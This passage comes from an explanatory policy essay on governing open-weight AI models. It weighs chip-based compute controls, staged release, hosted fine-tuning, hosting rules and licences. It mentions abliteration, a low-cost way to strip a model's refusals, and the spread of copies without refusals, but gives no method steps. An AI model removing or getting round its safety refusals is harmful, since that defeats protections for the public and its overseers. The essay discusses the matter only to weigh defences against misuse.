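Gomes' evidence that restriction pushes people towards less visible tools is weaker. In one survey he cites, 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. This shows that people ignore workplace bans, but not what would happen if a developer never released a dangerous model's weights.

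Gomes would rather put controls in computer chips. Secure hardware could verify what a processor is running and limit the computing power available to unverified tasks. People could then download models freely, but large-scale training and use would leave a record. He recognises that older chips would lack these features and that monitoring computation threatens civil liberties.

Abliteration, which removes a model's refusals, needs so little computing power that a limit low enough to catch it would also affect a great deal of ordinary work. Gomes's proposal therefore seems better suited to detecting large operations than to stopping abliteration. It would also give the countries that make and certify the chips more influence over everyone else's use of AI, which is close to the dependence he wants to avoid.

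The disagreement depends partly on what people could use instead of open weights. Restriction does much less harm if universities, hospitals and small security teams can get affordable supervised access. But Anthropic, for example, chooses which partners get access through Project Glasswing, and it may not choose a group in a country with few ties to American companies.

### Staged release and hosting rules

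*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release based on demonstrated safety and the risks of each case, so that developers don't have to choose between full openness and none. Thinking Machines suggests starting with online access for a limited group, then giving the public monitored access, and possibly releasing the weights at the end. Hosted fine-tuning can come before the weights are released. It lets customers adapt the model without receiving the weights, and the provider can still monitor use and revoke access. That control is a real security advantage, although Thinking Machines also has a commercial interest in this stage because it sells such a service, Tinker.

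Staged release gives small security teams early access if the developer will vet them. It can also serve interpretability researchers if the developer lets them examine the weights under supervision. It does little for a hospital that must keep its data on site, because it has to wait for the last stage. People who favour openness could accept staged release if the stages were short and the conditions for moving to the next stage were public.

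Delaying the release of a model's weights only gives defenders more time to prepare for misuse, so the length of the delay matters. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, but many devices go months without updates. Open-weight models currently lag closed models by an average of four months. If all open-weight developers waited another four months before releasing weights, defenders would have about eight months between a capability appearing in closed models and becoming freely available. But a developer that waits alone may lose users to a rival and give defenders little extra time. Long delays therefore probably require an agreement between companies or a law.

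Hosting rules can still apply after the last stage of a model's release. A platform could check the identity of people who upload modified frontier models, label copies that lack refusals and share reports of misuse with other platforms. Under these rules, security testers and novelists could still get a model that suits their work. Cloud companies could run similar checks on customers who rent the processors needed to run the largest models.

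Rules that rely on licences would achieve less. A model's use restrictions often disappear when people upload modified versions, according to *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (2026), as cited by Tse and colleagues. Platforms could require each new version to carry the original terms, but this would not help with R1 and GLM-5.3 Flash, because their MIT licence prohibits no uses.

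Hosting rules would be most effective for the largest models, because few people can store or run them without a company's help. These models are also the most dangerous once their refusals are removed. The rules will become less effective as computing gets cheaper. Gomes cites an estimate that the cost of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in the two years to October 2024. For a model that runs on a laptop, a platform can make the first copy with its refusals removed harder to find, but people can then share that copy without the platform.
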